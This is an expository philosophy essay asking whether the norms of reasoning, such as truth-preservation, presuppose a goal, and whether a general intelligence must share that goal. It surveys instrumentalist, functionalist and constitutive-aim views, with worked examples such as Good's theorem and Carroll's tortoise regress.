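# Do the norms of reasoning presuppose a goal, and does general intelligence inherit it?

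## What it means to say that the rules of reasoning need a goal

Norms of reasoning are the standards people use to judge whether thinking is good or bad. Philosophers agree on many of these standards but disagree about why we should follow them. One common answer is that the standards depend on a goal, usually truth, and that reasoning badly means reasoning in a way that tends to miss that goal. If that is right, it can seem to follow that anything able to reason well across many subjects, including an intelligent machine, must have the same goal.

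Two inferences show what needs explaining. Both start from the premise that if Mara is in Lisbon, she is in Portugal. Someone who also knows that she is in Lisbon can correctly infer that she is in Portugal. But someone who knows only that she is in Portugal makes a mistake by inferring that she is in Lisbon, since she might be in Porto. The inference is still a mistake even if she turns out to be in Lisbon.

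The good inference, unlike the bad one, is truth-preserving, which means that it cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* defines logical consequence as preserving truth necessarily and by virtue of logical form. The particular city and country therefore make no difference, and any inference in the pattern "if p then q; p; so q", which logicians call modus ponens, would do as well. Logicians write logical consequence as P₁, …, Pₙ ⊨ C, where the Ps are the premises and C is the conclusion.

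But why should failing to preserve truth make a step of thinking bad, when daydreams do not preserve truth either and nobody criticizes them for it? The obvious reply is that someone working out where Mara is, unlike a daydreamer, wants to get it right. That reply appeals to a goal. The dispute is over whether the reply is needed and, if so, whose goal it is and what kind of goal.

### Starting points, transitions and end-states

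Reasoning here means forming or revising an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, on the basis of other attitudes. A norm is a standard by which something can go well or badly, rightly or wrongly. Several norms apply to any stretch of reasoning at once, and in *Norms of Reasoning*, Conor McHugh (2024) complains that philosophers often conflate them. In his example, Ken believes that policies that hurt motorists are bad, concludes that a new carbon tax is bad, and on that basis forms an intention to campaign against it.

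Ken's reasoning can go wrong in more than one place. He may have no good grounds for thinking that the tax will hurt motorists, or he may have overlooked benefits that make up for the harm. Either way, he violates a norm of starting points, which concerns what a person reasons from and what he leaves out. Or he may never have connected the tax with motorists. Then his conclusion does not follow from what he started with, and he violates a norm of transitions, which concerns the step from the starting attitudes to the new one. Norms of end-states concern whether the attitude he finishes with, his intention to campaign, is justified. We can judge that it is unjustified without knowing where his reasoning went wrong.

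Transitions should be treated separately because a person can reason well from terrible intentions and beliefs. McHugh imagines two people with equally wicked intentions and equally stupid beliefs about how to carry them out. One then intends to take the step he thinks necessary, while the other intends not to take it. Both went wrong at the start, but the second makes a further mistake.

Truth-preservation belongs with the norms of transitions, but it does not cover all of them. Among McHugh's examples of good patterns is the move from "she told me that p" to "p", which is often reasonable but can lead from a truth to a falsehood, since people lie. Another is the move from intending an end, and believing that some means is necessary for it, to intending the means. Intentions are neither true nor false, so truth-preservation does not apply to this move. A step can also preserve truth without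 seeming to be reasoning at all. The step from "grass is green" to "79 is prime" can never go from truth to falsehood, because 79 could not fail to be prime. The same goes for a leap from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem with none of the proof in between. An argument that the norms of reasoning need a goal therefore has to deal with more than logic, even if logic supplies its clearest case.

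### The gap between logic and reasoning

Even with modus ponens, the logical fact and the norm differ. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Gilbert Harman (1984) argued that people miss this because they identify reasoning with proof. A proof is a structure of propositions in which each line follows from earlier ones. Reasoning is a procedure for changing one's mind, and it involves subtracting beliefs as well as adding them. Modus ponens relates a conditional and its first half to its second half, and doesn't involve beliefs. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) extended the point to the mathematics of probability and of decision, which defines consistency among degrees of belief or preferences but contains no advice about which to have. According to Hattiangadi's *Is Logic Normative?*, critics of the idea that logic is a normative subject like to add that one could read a whole logic textbook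 without meeting the word "ought".

An example from McHugh illustrates the difference. Suppose someone believes that the weather forecast is accurate and that it predicted sun for right now. It follows that the sun is out, but the sky is plainly overcast. The sensible response is to give up one of the two beliefs. Logic establishes that they cannot both be true if the sky is overcast, but it does not settle which one to give up.

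Harman made two further points against treating logical rules as rules for belief. One concerns trivial consequences, of which every belief has infinitely many. For example, the belief that Vienna is the capital of Austria entails "Vienna is the capital of Austria or Stalin was a lizard" (Steinberger 2017, *Consequence and normative guidance*), and any other claim could replace the one about Stalin. A person who tried to believe all of these consequences would waste a finite mind on trivialities. Harman allowed that people hold many obvious consequences implicitly, as most of them in some sense already believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002. He objected to the idea that they should explicitly adopt each one. Some consequences are out of reach in any case. Steinberger mentions theorems whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.

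The other point concerns contradictions, which in classical logic entail every proposition. Logicians call this principle explosion. An inference is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises cannot all be true, so any inference from them is valid. We can also derive an arbitrary conclusion step by step. Suppose that p and not-p are both true. From p it follows that either p is true or the moon is made of cheese. Not-p rules out the first option, so the moon is made of cheese.

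Yet people with inconsistent beliefs are not free to believe what they like. *Explosion and Reasoning* (Sgaravatti, 2025) gives the example of the logician Gottlob Frege, who learned from Bertrand Russell that one of his axioms led to a contradiction. Frege had not been irrational to believe the axiom. His beliefs therefore entailed that the moon is cheese, but he had no reason to think so. Harman went further and held that someone who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs, but lacks the time or ability to resolve it, may do best to live with it for a while and keep it isolated from the rest of her thinking. He added that any sensible person ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, which already guarantees that they cannot all be true.

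Philosophers draw different conclusions from this. Some take the case of contradiction to show that explosion is not a law of logic, an argument that Steinberger (2016) examined at length in *Explosion and the normativity of logic*. According to Sgaravatti, who also rejects the argument, Steinberger found no principle connecting logic with belief that was both plausible and strong enough to support it. McHugh thinks that both this argument and Harman's lose much of their force once one separates transitions from end-states. An inference from contradictory beliefs may be faultless as a transition and still leave the person with an unjustified belief, because the starting points were bad. The infinite list of trivial consequences is also less of a worry, since a transition can be good without being required. This is a fair answer to the charge that logic has nothing to do with good reasoning,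 but it doesn't refute Harman's basic observation that something has to be added to a fact about propositions before it bears on what anyone should think. Harman was less of a sceptic than his reputation suggests. He confessed to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special connection with reasoning, and he spent half of his paper on a theory of that connection that he admitted had failed.

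A goal is a natural candidate for the link between logic and the norms of reasoning. Steinberger (2017) sketches this idea, then complicates it. Reasoning about matters of fact aims at an accurate picture of the world. If a belief is true, so are its logical consequences, and if a set of beliefs is inconsistent, at least one of them is false. Someone who wants a true picture therefore has a use for logic. On Hattiangadi's account, Gillian Russell holds a similar view, that logic is purely descriptive and yields norms only when combined with a further norm, such as that one ought to have only true beliefs. Harman had also considered an interest in truth as the link, but he was wary of it because it seemed to him to lead to Lewis Carroll's puzzle about Achilles and the tortoise.

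### Why a rule cannot be one more premise

The puzzle comes from Lewis Carroll's dialogue of 1895 in the journal *Mind*. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes a step from Euclid's geometry, which in plainer words runs:

- (A) If two things each equal some third thing, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

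The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and invites Achilles to force it by logic to accept Z. Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, once Achilles has written it in his notebook as a further statement, C, but it still does not accept Z. Achilles then says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and this goes into the notebook as D. He protests that logic will now compel the Tortoise to give in. The Tortoise replies, "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down," so the claim that Z must be true if A, B, C and D are true becomes E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have written down about a thousand steps and have several million to go.

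Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that no response to the piece appeared in Carroll's lifetime. Philosophers of logic now consider it a classic, though they disagree about some of what it shows. Besson (2023), in *Norms, reasons and reasoning*, works through the main interpretations, which concern how knowing a logical principle bears on reasoning with it. The least controversial lesson is that a rule of inference cannot be just another premise, because someone who adds premises, however many, must still infer the conclusion from them.

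Harman interpreted the Tortoise as lacking a disposition. Merely saying "I accept the rule: from A and B, infer Z" would not help, because accepting a rule in the relevant sense means being ready to draw the conclusion. He denied that this gives logic a privileged place, since every inference, whether about triangles or train times, needs this kind of readiness.

The same regress arises if Achilles appeals to a goal instead of logic. Suppose he argues that the Tortoise wants true beliefs, and that Z is true if A and B are, so it should believe Z. The Tortoise can write down both claims as further premises and still not accept Z. Harman objected to the appeal to truth in a similar way. A person who relied on the thought "my premises are true, and if they are true then so is the conclusion" would already be making an inference, and would need a justification for that one. So if the norms of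 reasoning rest on a goal, the goal must support them in some way other than as a premise. It might, for example, shape the reasoner's dispositions, or explain from outside the reasoning why some dispositions count as good ones.

### Four senses of "goal"

The word "goal" covers several things, and it is easy to slide between them.

In the plainest sense, the goal can be an *end that the reasoner has*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is trying to find Ann knows that she is either in the museum or at the concert, learns that she is not in the museum, and infers that she is at the concert. Someone with the same information but no interest in Ann would not have the end of finding her and might never bother with the inference.

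A *constitutive aim* is an aim that must guide an activity for it to count as that activity. For reasoning, McHugh writes, it would be an aim that thinking must in some sense have to be reasoning rather than, say, free association. Anyone who reasons would have this aim, whatever else she wanted. Philosophers have proposed several: responding to reasons, achieving coherence, acquiring fitting attitudes (attitudes that get their objects right, as a belief does when it is true), and even rationalising attitudes one already holds. McHugh observes that an aim such as coherence or rationalisation would let a reasoner start from almost any attitudes, true or false.

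A *function* is what designers, training or natural selection have shaped something to do, whether or not it wants to do it. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire works badly because it has failed to detect smoke, even though it has no desire to detect it.

Finally, people sometimes say "goal" when they mean only a *bare standard*, with no purpose behind it. A reader can tell that a fifteen-line poem doesn't fit the traditional sonnet form by counting the lines, without asking what the poet intended or what sonnets are for. Similarly, one can sort inferences by whether they preserve truth without deciding whether preserving truth serves any purpose.

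Norms also differ in whom they apply to. A hypothetical norm applies to someone only because of a goal that person has. In McHugh's example, Jim intends to take the first train and knows that he must get up early to catch it. If he gives up that plan and has no other goal that getting up early would serve, he is no longer required to do so. A categorical norm applies to someone whatever that person's goals are. Many people think moral norms are categorical, so that the norm against cruelty applies even to someone who has no wish to be kind.

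It is not obvious whether the norms of reasoning depend on a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article notes that the rules of chess bind a person only as long as she wishes to play, and that logic does not seem optional in that way. But the same passage treats the norms of logic as answerable to epistemic aims, which are aims to do with belief, evidence and knowledge. For example, if two logics both preserve truth but one licenses more conclusions, a person who wants true beliefs has reason to prefer the one that licenses more.

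Both views have defenders. Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, justifies induction and deduction as means to different ends. Hanna (2006), in *Rationality and Logic*, defends the broadly Kantian view that categorical principles govern a logical capacity that all rational human animals share. Frege also belongs on the categorical side. He wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how one should think "if one is to think at all", but he did not mean this condition to exempt any thinker.

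### The argument in five steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument from the norms of reasoning to the goals of an intelligent system runs as follows.

1. Norms of reasoning separate doing it well from doing it badly.
2. There is "well" and "badly" only relative to a goal.
3. So norms of reasoning, truth-preservation among them, presuppose a goal.
4. General intelligence includes reasoning by these norms.
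5. So a general intelligence has that goal.

General intelligence here means the ability to reason and learn well across domains. People disagree about whether this ability includes reasoning about which goals to have.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4 only if we also assume that whoever reasons by certain norms has the goal those norms presuppose. The word "goal" must also keep one meaning throughout. If it means a bare standard, step 2 is close to a truism, and step 5 means only that one can assess an intelligent system's reasoning. If it means an end that the reasoner has, step 5 is a striking claim about what such a system wants, and step 2 is open to serious doubt. Steps 2 and 3 also refer to "a goal", but different norms might depend on different goals, as induction and deduction do on Huber's account.

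The main positions part company at different points:

- An instrumentalist, who holds that epistemic norms are hypothetical and that reasoning well is a means to something wanted, accepts steps 1 to 3 with "goal" meaning an end of the reasoner's, and can accept step 5 only in the weak form that an intelligent system has some end or other which good reasoning serves.
- A constitutive-aim theorist accepts steps 1 to 3 with "goal" meaning an aim internal to reasoning, and can go on to accept step 5 at least for as long as the system is reasoning.
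- A defender of aimless inference accepts step 1 but denies step 2, and so has no reason to grant steps 3 and 5.
- A Kantian accepts step 1 and denies step 2 for any goal that a thinker merely happens to have, while leaving room for ends that reason sets for itself, which might support a conclusion like step 5 by another route.
- A defender of the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake), can accept steps 1 to 4 and denies step 5 if the goal it speaks of is a final one.

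## The view that rules of reasoning are advice to people who want something

Jim should get up early because the first train leaves early and he wants to catch it. Instrumentalists think that epistemic norms also combine an ordinary fact with a desire. It is an ordinary fact that some habits of thought lead to true beliefs more often than others. On their view, people should adopt the better habits because they want true beliefs, or want things that true beliefs help them get.

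The American philosopher W. V. Quine called the study of epistemic norms "a branch of engineering" and "the technology of truth-seeking", as quoted in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber 2013). The comparison shows much of the view's appeal. An engineer can use the load and physics to work out which beam a bridge should have, without believing in any special facts about what beams ought to be like. Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, call the rival position intrinsicalism. It treats it as a brute fact that people ought to believe in line with their evidence. Instrumentalists do without this extra fact, and they need only one kind of norm for both reasoning and practical tasks such as catching a train.

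Proponents of this view can also answer someone who asks why she should care whether her beliefs are justified, by pointing to what she stands to lose. According to *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, the answer has to come from outside epistemology anyway. A person can have a moral reason to be moral, but it is much less clear what a purely epistemic reason to want true beliefs would be.

### Foley's goal and Kornblith's

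Instrumentalists disagree about which goal matters. Richard Foley, in *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1987), chose the goal of now having true beliefs and now not having false ones. The goal needs both parts because a person could have true beliefs by believing everything and avoid false ones by believing nothing. The word "now" means that a belief's later benefits don't count. If a student will learn far more chemistry over the next ten years by believing today, against her evidence, that she has a gift for it, that belief may be a good means to having true beliefs later, but it is a bad means to having them now. Foley also took the person's own point of view, so a belief is rational for her if, on careful reflection, she would consider it an effective means to this goal.

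Foley's account doesn't show that everybody has the goal. In Lockard's terms (*Epistemic instrumentalism*), it is an "intellectualist" form of the view, because its ends are themselves epistemic. Hilary Kornblith, in *Epistemic Normativity* (1993), started from ends of any kind. In his example, a buyer choosing between two toasters has to work out what would follow from each purchase, value those consequences and do some arithmetic. The result will show which toaster serves her interests only if the beliefs behind it are true. The same goes for someone choosing a career or a hiding place. On Kornblith's view, anyone who wants anything therefore has a reason to care about truth.

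Kornblith argues that we have to judge our cognitive systems by whether they lead to truth, whatever else we value, rather than judge them directly by how well they serve our goals and prefer a comforting falsehood whenever it serves those goals better. His reason, which Simion quotes in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, is that we rely on these same systems to evaluate what serves our goals, and need them to do it accurately. A person who believed whatever pleased her would also judge how well this was working by what pleased her. On this view, epistemic norms are hypothetical, but they apply to every creature with desires.

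### What a forecast is worth

A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 makes part of this claim exact. It concerns someone who has to choose among several options and can first find something out for free. Let EU(a) stand for the expected utility of option a, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let E₁, …, Eₙ stand for the things she might find out. Then

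Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) × maxₐ EU(a | Eᵢ) ≥ maxₐ EU(a).

The right-hand side is the value of choosing straight away. The left-hand side is the value, as she estimates it beforehand, of looking first and then choosing the best option given what she finds. Looking first cannot be worse on average, because she could still choose the option that seemed best at the outset, which would leave her expected utility unchanged. She can also switch if another option turns out to be better.

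The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The information costs nothing, arrives before the choice and leaves the options as they were.
- The possible findings exclude one another and cover every case, and she will learn for certain which one is true.
- She will conditionalise, which means moving to the probabilities she already assigns given what she has learned, and will then choose the option with the highest expected utility.
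- Finding out does not matter to her in itself, and it changes nothing in the world except through her choice.

Suppose that Mara is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and that the probability of rain is 0.4.

| Option | Dry (0.6) | Rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go without | 5 | −10 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1 |

Without a forecast, she should take the umbrella, and her expected utility is 0. With a free and perfect forecast, she can leave it at home on dry days and carry it on wet ones, which gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3, so the forecast is worth 3 to her. A forecast that was right 80 per cent of the time in either kind of weather would be worth 1.6. One that was right only 55 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because she should still take the umbrella after a forecast of dry weather.

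The forecast is useful to Mara only if she reasons well from it. She knows that if the forecast is for rain, it will rain, so when she hears that rain is forecast, she infers that it will rain. Someone who always drew the opposite conclusion would carry an umbrella in the sun and get soaked in the rain, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −4. Anyone who minds getting wet therefore has a reason to prefer the truth-preserving inference, and that reason comes entirely from not wanting to get wet.

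Suppose that Mara could also learn, without effort, whether the number of blades of grass in Central Park is even. The answer will never affect which of her options is best, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and learning it is worth exactly 0, unless one counts accuracy as valuable in itself, as accuracy-first epistemologists do. Good's theorem therefore supports Kornblith only about truths that could change a decision.

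### Evidence about things one does not care about

Thomas Kelly based an influential objection on truths of this kind in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). He had no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and none of his goals depended on what he believed about it. Yet if he came across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have strong reasons to believe it. He added that he would have the same reasons if he had looked for the evidence because he wanted to know. If epistemic reasons came from goals, they should weaken as the goal weakens and disappear when it does. Kelly therefore calls instrumentalism "ultimately indefensible" in *Online Papers*, a page that summarises his work.

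In other cases the person would rather not know. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, describe Max, who has missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch it after work. A colleague shouts to him that Lucia, his favourite character, dies. Max now has excellent evidence for something he badly wanted not to learn. They also describe Alexei, who finds good evidence that his wife is having an affair. He knows that believing it will turn him cold towards her and end a marriage he values as highly as anything. He persuades himself that she is faithful. That may be the best thing for him, but he has still believed against his evidence.

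None of these cases contradicts Good's theorem. Russell's handedness is like the grass example. For Max, finding out is bad in itself. Alexei's belief would affect his marriage through his manner, whether or not he chose to be cold. These two cases violate the theorem's last assumption, so the instrumentalist cannot use the theorem to explain them.

Kelly still gives goals a role in thinking. He describes skill in theoretical reasoning as sensitivity to two very different kinds of reasons. For example, a person's goals might determine whether Russell's handedness is worth looking into, but what they should believe about it depends on the evidence.

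### Wider goals, or no reason at all

An instrumentalist can reply that Kelly overlooked a goal. Perhaps Max does want the truth about the series, but his wish for suspense outweighs that desire. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard University seminar handout, allows that this might work for films but asks what could outweigh the goal when the truth is trivial. Hannon and Woodard quote Patrick Bondy, who finds it "dogmatic and a little bit desperate" to claim that everyone values every true belief at least slightly.

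Many non-philosophers seem to make a similar assumption, however. Müller and Díaz gave American participants short stories about people who come across facts that do not interest them. In one, a friend insists on telling Nancy that the state beverage of Delaware is milk. Kelly's argument requires that Nancy would not even prefer a true belief about this to a false one. In the first study, 69 of 189 participants said that the character had this preference, and in the second, 106 of 301 did. These participants may have meant that Nancy does not want a belief about Delaware's beverage but, if she is going to have one, would prefer it to be true. That conditional preference would be enough to support a norm of transitions, since such a norm does not require her to form any belief. But someone could lack this preference.

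Another suggestion is that trivial errors lead to further errors. In Mark Schroeder's example, Mary wants new shoes and is wrong about how many moons Jupiter has. That mistake might lead to others, and eventually to one that keeps her from getting the shoes. But the chance of this is tiny, so any reason based on it should be weak, yet Mary's evidence about Jupiter's moons can be as strong as her evidence about shoe shops.

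Some instrumentalists appeal instead to the general policy of following evidence, which serves nearly everyone's ends, though not every time. Hannon and Woodard compare this to following a usually reliable map when one has good reason to think it is wrong about the road ahead. The comparison is a little unfair, because people are bad at telling in advance which careless beliefs will be harmless, and carelessness can become a habit. But Alexei knows quite well what he would lose by holding his belief, and the policy gives him no further reason to accept that loss.

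Christopher Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen appeal to the aims a person should have, whether or not she has them. On Steglich-Petersen's version, evidence by itself only permits a belief. A person has a reason to form the belief if she also has a practical reason to find out the truth. For example, someone about to put a chemical on his lawn may have a practical reason to find out whether it harms the environment. This idea did best in the surveys. Participants who thought the character should develop a preference for believing in line with the available information were also more likely to say that she ought to believe the fact in question, and no other proposed explanation predicted that answer once the researchers controlled for the rest. But the two statements are so similar that the result is weak evidence about which explains the other, and Müller and Díaz admit that an intrinsicalist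 could agree with both. They also report that Steglich-Petersen concedes his version is no longer easy to naturalise, because it relies on facts about what people should aim at.

An instrumentalist could instead accept the implication that Kelly has no reason to believe that Russell was left-handed. Most people would disagree. Even participants who accepted that the character had good evidence for the fact and no interest in it tended to agree that she ought to believe it, with an average rating of about 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Hannon and Woodard object that we would still criticise a mother who believed, plainly against her evidence, that her son was innocent of a crime, however much she had to gain from the belief. But the criticism may not imply that she has a reason to believe otherwise. An instrumentalist can agree that someone with no interest in Mara reasons badly if they infer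 that she is in Lisbon from the fact that she is in Portugal, while denying that the mistake has to matter to that person.

### Standards that apply without binding

Wrenn's *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* develops this distinction in reply to a different objection, Harvey Siegel's argument that hypothetical norms cannot exist without categorical ones. Take Mark, a smoker, and the rule that to improve your health you should stop smoking. For the rule to bind Mark, he must want better health, believe that stopping will improve it, and be justified in believing so. If the rules of justification are also hypothetical, they bind Mark only if he justifiably believes that following them promotes his epistemic goals. That belief needs a further rule to justify it, and so on without end. Siegel concluded that some epistemic rules must bind people whatever they want or believe.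 He returned to the subject in *Epistemic Rationality: Not (Just) Instrumental* (2019).

Like Achilles, Mark never gets to the end because every rule requires him to have one more belief. Wrenn answers that Mark does not need to be bound by a rule to have a justified belief. The rule only has to apply to him, meaning that we can sensibly assess him by it. In blackjack, a player who is dealt 11 against a dealer's 6 should double his bet if he wants to win as much as possible. If Jeff doubles, he has made a good bet even if he is trying to lose money, has never heard of the rule, or learned it from someone he knows to give terrible advice. A belief can likewise be justified because the person formed it by a method that tends to lead to truth, even if he has no view about the method.

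Wrenn also doubts that epistemic norms oblige anyone. We might blame a grocer who ignored signs that his milk had gone off, but for selling bad milk rather than for reasoning badly. If someone on the other side of the world ignores the evidence, decides that alien spacecraft visit the Earth and never tells anyone, we just find him odd. We react much more strongly to a stranger who tortures a cat, even though the torture affects us no more than the belief does. The comparison isn't decisive, since the cat suffers and the belief hurts nobody. It may show only that epistemic obligations are weak.

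A person who wants true beliefs may still need a categorical rule that requires taking the means to one's ends. Wrenn accepts this but treats the rule as part of practical rationality in general. Christine Korsgaard, however, has argued that such a rule depends on other norms.

Wrenn's answer stops the regress, but the goal that makes Jeff's bet good is winning, and Jeff may not have that goal. If beliefs are similar, then "well" and "badly" in step 2 are relative to a goal that somebody could have, and step 3 no longer implies that the reasoner has it. According to the Harvard handout, Kelly complains that such a view is no longer about instrumental rationality, which depends on a person's actual goals. The handout also reports Stephen Grimm's objection that when we call a belief unjustified, we seem to reproach the believer as well as score a performance. Wrenn suggests that we react this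 way because we depend on other people's beliefs, both when we take their word for something and when they act on our behalf.

### Norms that a community needs

Hannon and Woodard base their theory of where epistemic norms come from on this dependence. No one can find out everything alone, so people pool what they know, and this exposes them to each other's laziness and wishful thinking. If they all form beliefs by the same reliable rules, they can accept each other's conclusions without rechecking the evidence. A community therefore benefits from having shared norms and enforcing them. Hannon and Woodard hold that the norms are "in force because they are enforced", for example when people criticise those who believe carelessly and stop trusting what they say.

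This accounts for Kelly's cases without assuming that he has a hidden interest in Russell. The purpose belongs to the practice, which would work badly if people could excuse themselves by saying that they did not care. It works better still if they don't think of it as serving a purpose. Hannon and Woodard take this point from Bernard Williams, who argued that people must value accuracy and sincerity for their own sake if others are to rely on them. In their second study, Müller and Díaz found no significant link between what participants thought the character ought to believe and what they thought her social group valued. This result is compatible with the theory, because people who had absorbed the norms in the way Williams describes would not have the group's aims in mind.

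A community may need a rule without each member having a reason to follow it. Michelle Dyke, who also defends a social version of instrumentalism, holds that members have epistemic reasons because of the group's aims. Her critics ask how a group's aims could give a reason to someone who does not share them. On Grimm's version, we are obliged to preserve whatever might turn out to be useful to others, which seems to imply that we may not crumple up a piece of paper that somebody might want. Hannon and Woodard avoid the problem by making a weaker claim. They call epistemic norms inescapable, because they apply to people whatever their goals, but not "strongly categorical", because they do not automatically give anyone a reason to comply. On their view, a person who gained nothing from believing responsibly would be open to criticism but have no reason to change, though they think such people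 are extremely rare.

That puts epistemic norms close to etiquette, which also applies to people who do not care about it. But a community could have had other table manners, whereas rules of reasoning that often led from truth to falsehood would defeat the purpose of sharing information. The theory has more trouble with someone outside any community. A castaway who reasons from "she is in Portugal" to "she is in Lisbon" has made a mistake, though nobody will ever rely on his word or think less of him. Hannon and Woodard can reply that we are applying our standards to him from a distance. But then the inference is bad because it can lead from truth to falsehood, and the community explains only why people criticize it.

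### Functions in place of desires

Like Kornblith, Mona Simion wants to fit epistemic norms into the natural world, but she thinks it is a mistake to start from desires. Whether true beliefs best satisfy our desires is an empirical question, and Kornblith answers it without empirical evidence. Some psychologists have argued that people do better with a slightly flattering picture of themselves. Simion doubts that this is true in general, but evidence would have to settle it. Desires can also be bad. A heavy smoker's true beliefs about where to buy cigarettes help him get what he wants, but it is odd to think that epistemic norms get their authority from serving such desires. Finally, if true beliefs matter only because they help satisfy desires, they seem to add nothing once the desires are satisfied, just as good coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

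Simion proposes to derive the norms from functions. On her definition, a trait has the function of producing an effect if it produced that effect in the past, the effect was beneficial, and this benefit helps explain why the trait still exists. Hearts pumped blood, this kept our ancestors alive, and that is partly why we have hearts. A heart therefore has a proper way of working, whatever its owner wants. She argues that our cognitive capacities have the function of generating knowledge, which helped our ancestors find food and avoid predators. A belief is justified, at least at first sight, if it comes from a properly working capacity of this kind. Such a capacity can malfunction by ignoring easily available evidence. In an example she takes from Kornblith, a vain young physicist is so eager for praise that he does not hear a colleague's devastating objection to his paper.

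The account handles Kelly's cases easily, since someone who ignores clear evidence about Russell is malfunctioning whether or not he cares. It also fits Harman's point about trivial consequences. Capacities like ours can take in only a limited amount, so Simion concludes that nobody has to believe very long conjunctions or every truth of arithmetic.

It is less clear why anyone should care about a function. Some mafia practices persist because they work, and they too have standards of proper performance. Simion answers that epistemic norms carry more weight because knowledge is generally good for our survival. She would accept that they had lost this extra weight if knowledge ever stopped being good for survival. Philosophers have also long objected to the reliance of such theories on history. If a freak accident assembled an exact duplicate of Mara out of loose atoms, the duplicate's capacities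 would have no past and so, on this definition, no function, but she could still reason well or badly about the weather.

Steps 1 to 3 hold on Simion's account if "goal" means a function. But a creature whose capacities have that function might not want to know the truth about anything.

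## The view that reasoning has a built-in aim

In *What is Reasoning?*, McHugh and Way (2018) think reasoning has an aim of its own, and that someone whose thinking lacked this aim would not be reasoning. Their account of good and bad reasoning relies on neither evolutionary history nor desires, so it would cover even Mara's accidental duplicate.

They use "reasoning" to mean something a person does consciously, as opposed to automatic processing in the brain. For example, someone who intends to get beer, and believes that this requires going to the shop, may form the intention to go. A bang on the head could also leave someone with a new intention, but nobody would call that reasoning, and an account of reasoning has to explain why.

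### Reasoning badly and not reasoning at all

According to Ralph Wedgwood, to reason is to form a belief or intention in response to the fact that one's existing attitudes make it rational. This covers someone who believes that Mara is in Lisbon and infers that she is in Portugal. It leaves out someone who makes the mistaken inference from Portugal to Lisbon, because believing that Mara is in Portugal does not make it rational to believe that she is in Lisbon. Yet that person is reasoning too. Wedgwood meant his account to cover only good reasoning, and suggested that bad reasoning is parasitic on it. McHugh and Way complain that he does not explain how.

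He could say that a bad reasoner wrongly *takes* her premises to support her conclusion. But if taking means believing, she needs a further belief to connect her premises with her conclusion, and then another after that, which is the Tortoise's regress. If it means treating the premises as reasons, it is hard to see what this involves apart from reasoning from them.

John Broome's account has no trouble with bad reasoning. He holds that people reason when they follow a rule for getting from the contents of some conscious attitudes to the content of a new one, and the rule may be a bad one. McHugh and Way think that this lets in too much. They list four rules, which in plainer words are:

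- R1: Whenever a proposition occurs to you, believe it.
- R2: Whenever you believe anything, intend to murder everyone.
- R3: Whenever you have an attitude to the proposition that there is a spider around, drop that attitude.
- R4: Whenever you believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the snow will melt, believe that you hear trumpets.

Someone with a phobia might follow R3 to keep calm. R4 is Broome's own example, and he insisted that anyone who derived its conclusion by following it would be reasoning. McHugh and Way reply that "derive" cannot simply mean "reason", because that would make the account circular. They also point out that someone could follow R4 while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets.

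McHugh and Way allow that following R4 could be reasoning. Suppose a villager believes the town band comes out to play whenever the snow melts. He might follow R4 in an honest attempt to work out what he is hearing, while his neighbour follows it as a joke. Both men follow the same rule, so McHugh and Way locate the difference in what each is trying to do.

### Good as reasoning

McHugh and Way argue that reasoning is what Judith Jarvis Thomson calls a goodness-fixing kind. Knives are an example, because what it is to be a knife settles what it takes to be a good one. Pebbles are different, because a good pebble is usually good for some purpose, such as skimming across a lake, and someone who needs a doorstop will want a different one. When we call a piece of reasoning good, we don't mean that it serves some project of the thinker's, since a fallacy can do that very well if it happens to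 lead to the right answer.

The standard for a good knife comes from its function, which is to cut. Similarly, a person builds a house well if it provides shelter, which is the aim of building one. Thomson thought that some goodness-fixing kinds, meaning kinds that set the standard for being a good member of them, have no function or aim, such as tigers and beefsteak tomatoes. McHugh and Way doubt that anything can be good as a tiger. If it can, they say, the standard comes from what it is for an organism to flourish, and reasoning is not an organism. They conclude that reasoning probably gets its standard from an aim.

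This is their case for step 2 as it applies to reasoning, and they offer it as a natural hypothesis rather than a proof. A handful of examples cannot rule out a bare standard, like the rule that a sonnet has fourteen lines. Support for the hypothesis has to come from what it explains.

### Attitudes that get things right

Coherence is one candidate for the aim of reasoning. McHugh and Way (2016), in *What is Good Reasoning?*, object that a person can become coherent by reasoning badly. For example, someone who believes she ought to apologise but does not intend to could resolve the conflict by thinking, "I am not going to apologise, so it is fine not to." McHugh and Way also doubt that coherence is worth having for its own sake.

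Another candidate for the aim of reasoning, getting attitudes that there is some reason to have, is too easy to achieve. There is some reason for almost any attitude, even intending to eat one's car, so nobody would need to reason to get attitudes like that.

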